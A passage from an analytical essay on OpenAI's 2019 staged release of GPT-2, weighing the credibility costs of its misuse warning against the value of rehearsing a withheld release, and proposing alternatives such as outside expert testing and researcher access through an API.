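Shevlane explains why researchers were likely to hear the warning as a boast. Scientists earn credit for creating something new and powerful, and those same qualities often make a model risky, so a laboratory can hardly warn about its own work without seeming to claim a breakthrough. University researchers already resented the attention that company laboratories got for their papers. OpenAI needed unusually good evidence to overcome that suspicion, but it offered very little.

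OpenAI still had good reasons to tell the public something. GPT-2 amazed every layperson Howard spoke to, so a demonstration could get people to take the risks seriously. OpenAI also feared that Google would publish something similar first.

But none of this required OpenAI to announce four kinds of misuse before testing them. It could have shown what GPT-2 wrote, said it did not yet know how dangerous this was, and listed the tests it would run before deciding on a release. The fear that Google would publish a comparable model first was a weak reason to skip the tests. If Google had done so, OpenAI would have lost its chance to lead the discussion, but withholding GPT-2 would also have become largely pointless.

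The public demonstration was therefore reasonable, but the warning went further than the evidence supported. OpenAI's careful wording made this a smaller mistake than many critics claimed.

### Was it worth doing as a rehearsal?

A rehearsal can be worthwhile even if p is close to zero, because its benefits come when a more dangerous model arrives. In the earlier example, a false alarm had a credibility cost of 1 because it made people's response to a later warning 2% less effective. A rehearsal that made the response 2% more effective would gain 1, roughly cancelling that cost.

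In February 2019 nobody could say which effect would be larger. The evidence that bigger models worked better made it likely that developers would need some practice at withholding them. According to Shevlane, OpenAI was then the only prominent AI laboratory arguing publicly that safety concerns should limit what it published, so no one else was likely to go first. OpenAI was also open about wanting this practice.

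Some of the practice began quickly. In March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner for researchers and managers, who could not agree on whether companies should check their papers for malicious uses before publication. But one guest, a leader at a major company laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check. OpenAI could not have counted on this result in February, but it had reason to hope for something like it.

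A badly run rehearsal risked teaching people to laugh at the next warning. Clark came to think that the slow release had provoked people, and he now prefers to support a few ideas that would be good in any future. He still supports one such idea from the February post, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. That proposal would have been sensible whether or not GPT-2 proved harmful.

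OpenAI had good reason to rehearse withholding a model with GPT-2, which was probably not very dangerous. Because other developers were supposed to learn from the trial, OpenAI also had reason to run it well. A useful example would have included tests before the announcement and some idea of which results would lead to a release.

### What else could OpenAI have done?

OpenAI did get some outside advice on its post, in which it thanked several people for comments on drafts, including the language researcher Sam Bowman and the law professors Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof. But commenting on a draft is different from testing a model. OpenAI could have given GPT-2 to a few outside specialists for some weeks before the announcement, under an agreement like the ones it later made with its research partners. Robin told Shevlane that AI researchers had no idea how people might use such a model to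 topple a government in East Africa, but that disinformation experts would know. Tests by such experts would probably have improved the estimate of p, though they would have taken a few weeks and carried some risk of a leak.

Wider access for researchers might also have slowed the copying. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI's partnership programme offered his group only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld versions. The group could not get the weights or change how the model picked its words, so it built Grover instead. The two Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 at first but had not got access. OpenAI could have foreseen that researchers without access would build their own models.

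This option was risky because every group with the weights could leak them, and OpenAI had too few staff to supervise hundreds of projects. A safer compromise was to let researchers type their own prompts into the model without downloading it, as OpenAI was already letting some journalists do in February. This would not have satisfied Zellers, but it would have answered the complaint that reporters had seen more of GPT-2 than scientists had.

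A quiet delay would have damaged OpenAI's credibility the least. OpenAI could have published the paper, withheld the larger versions and said little about danger. Facebook did something similar in July 2019 with Pluribus, its poker-playing program, which it reportedly kept private because people might use it to cheat online. A quiet delay would fall closer to the table's first column, where the threshold is only 5% if e is 0.2.

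But silence would have given other developers no reason to hold back similar models, so e might have been lower too. It would also have wasted the chance to rehearse.

On the evidence available in February, the best choice was probably to delay release for about three months, with a fixed date for review. OpenAI could have let researchers try the model through its own servers from the first day, and tested the model for at least fake news and spam before warning about them. OpenAI knew enough at the time to do all of this, and by August it had research partners studying several of these questions.
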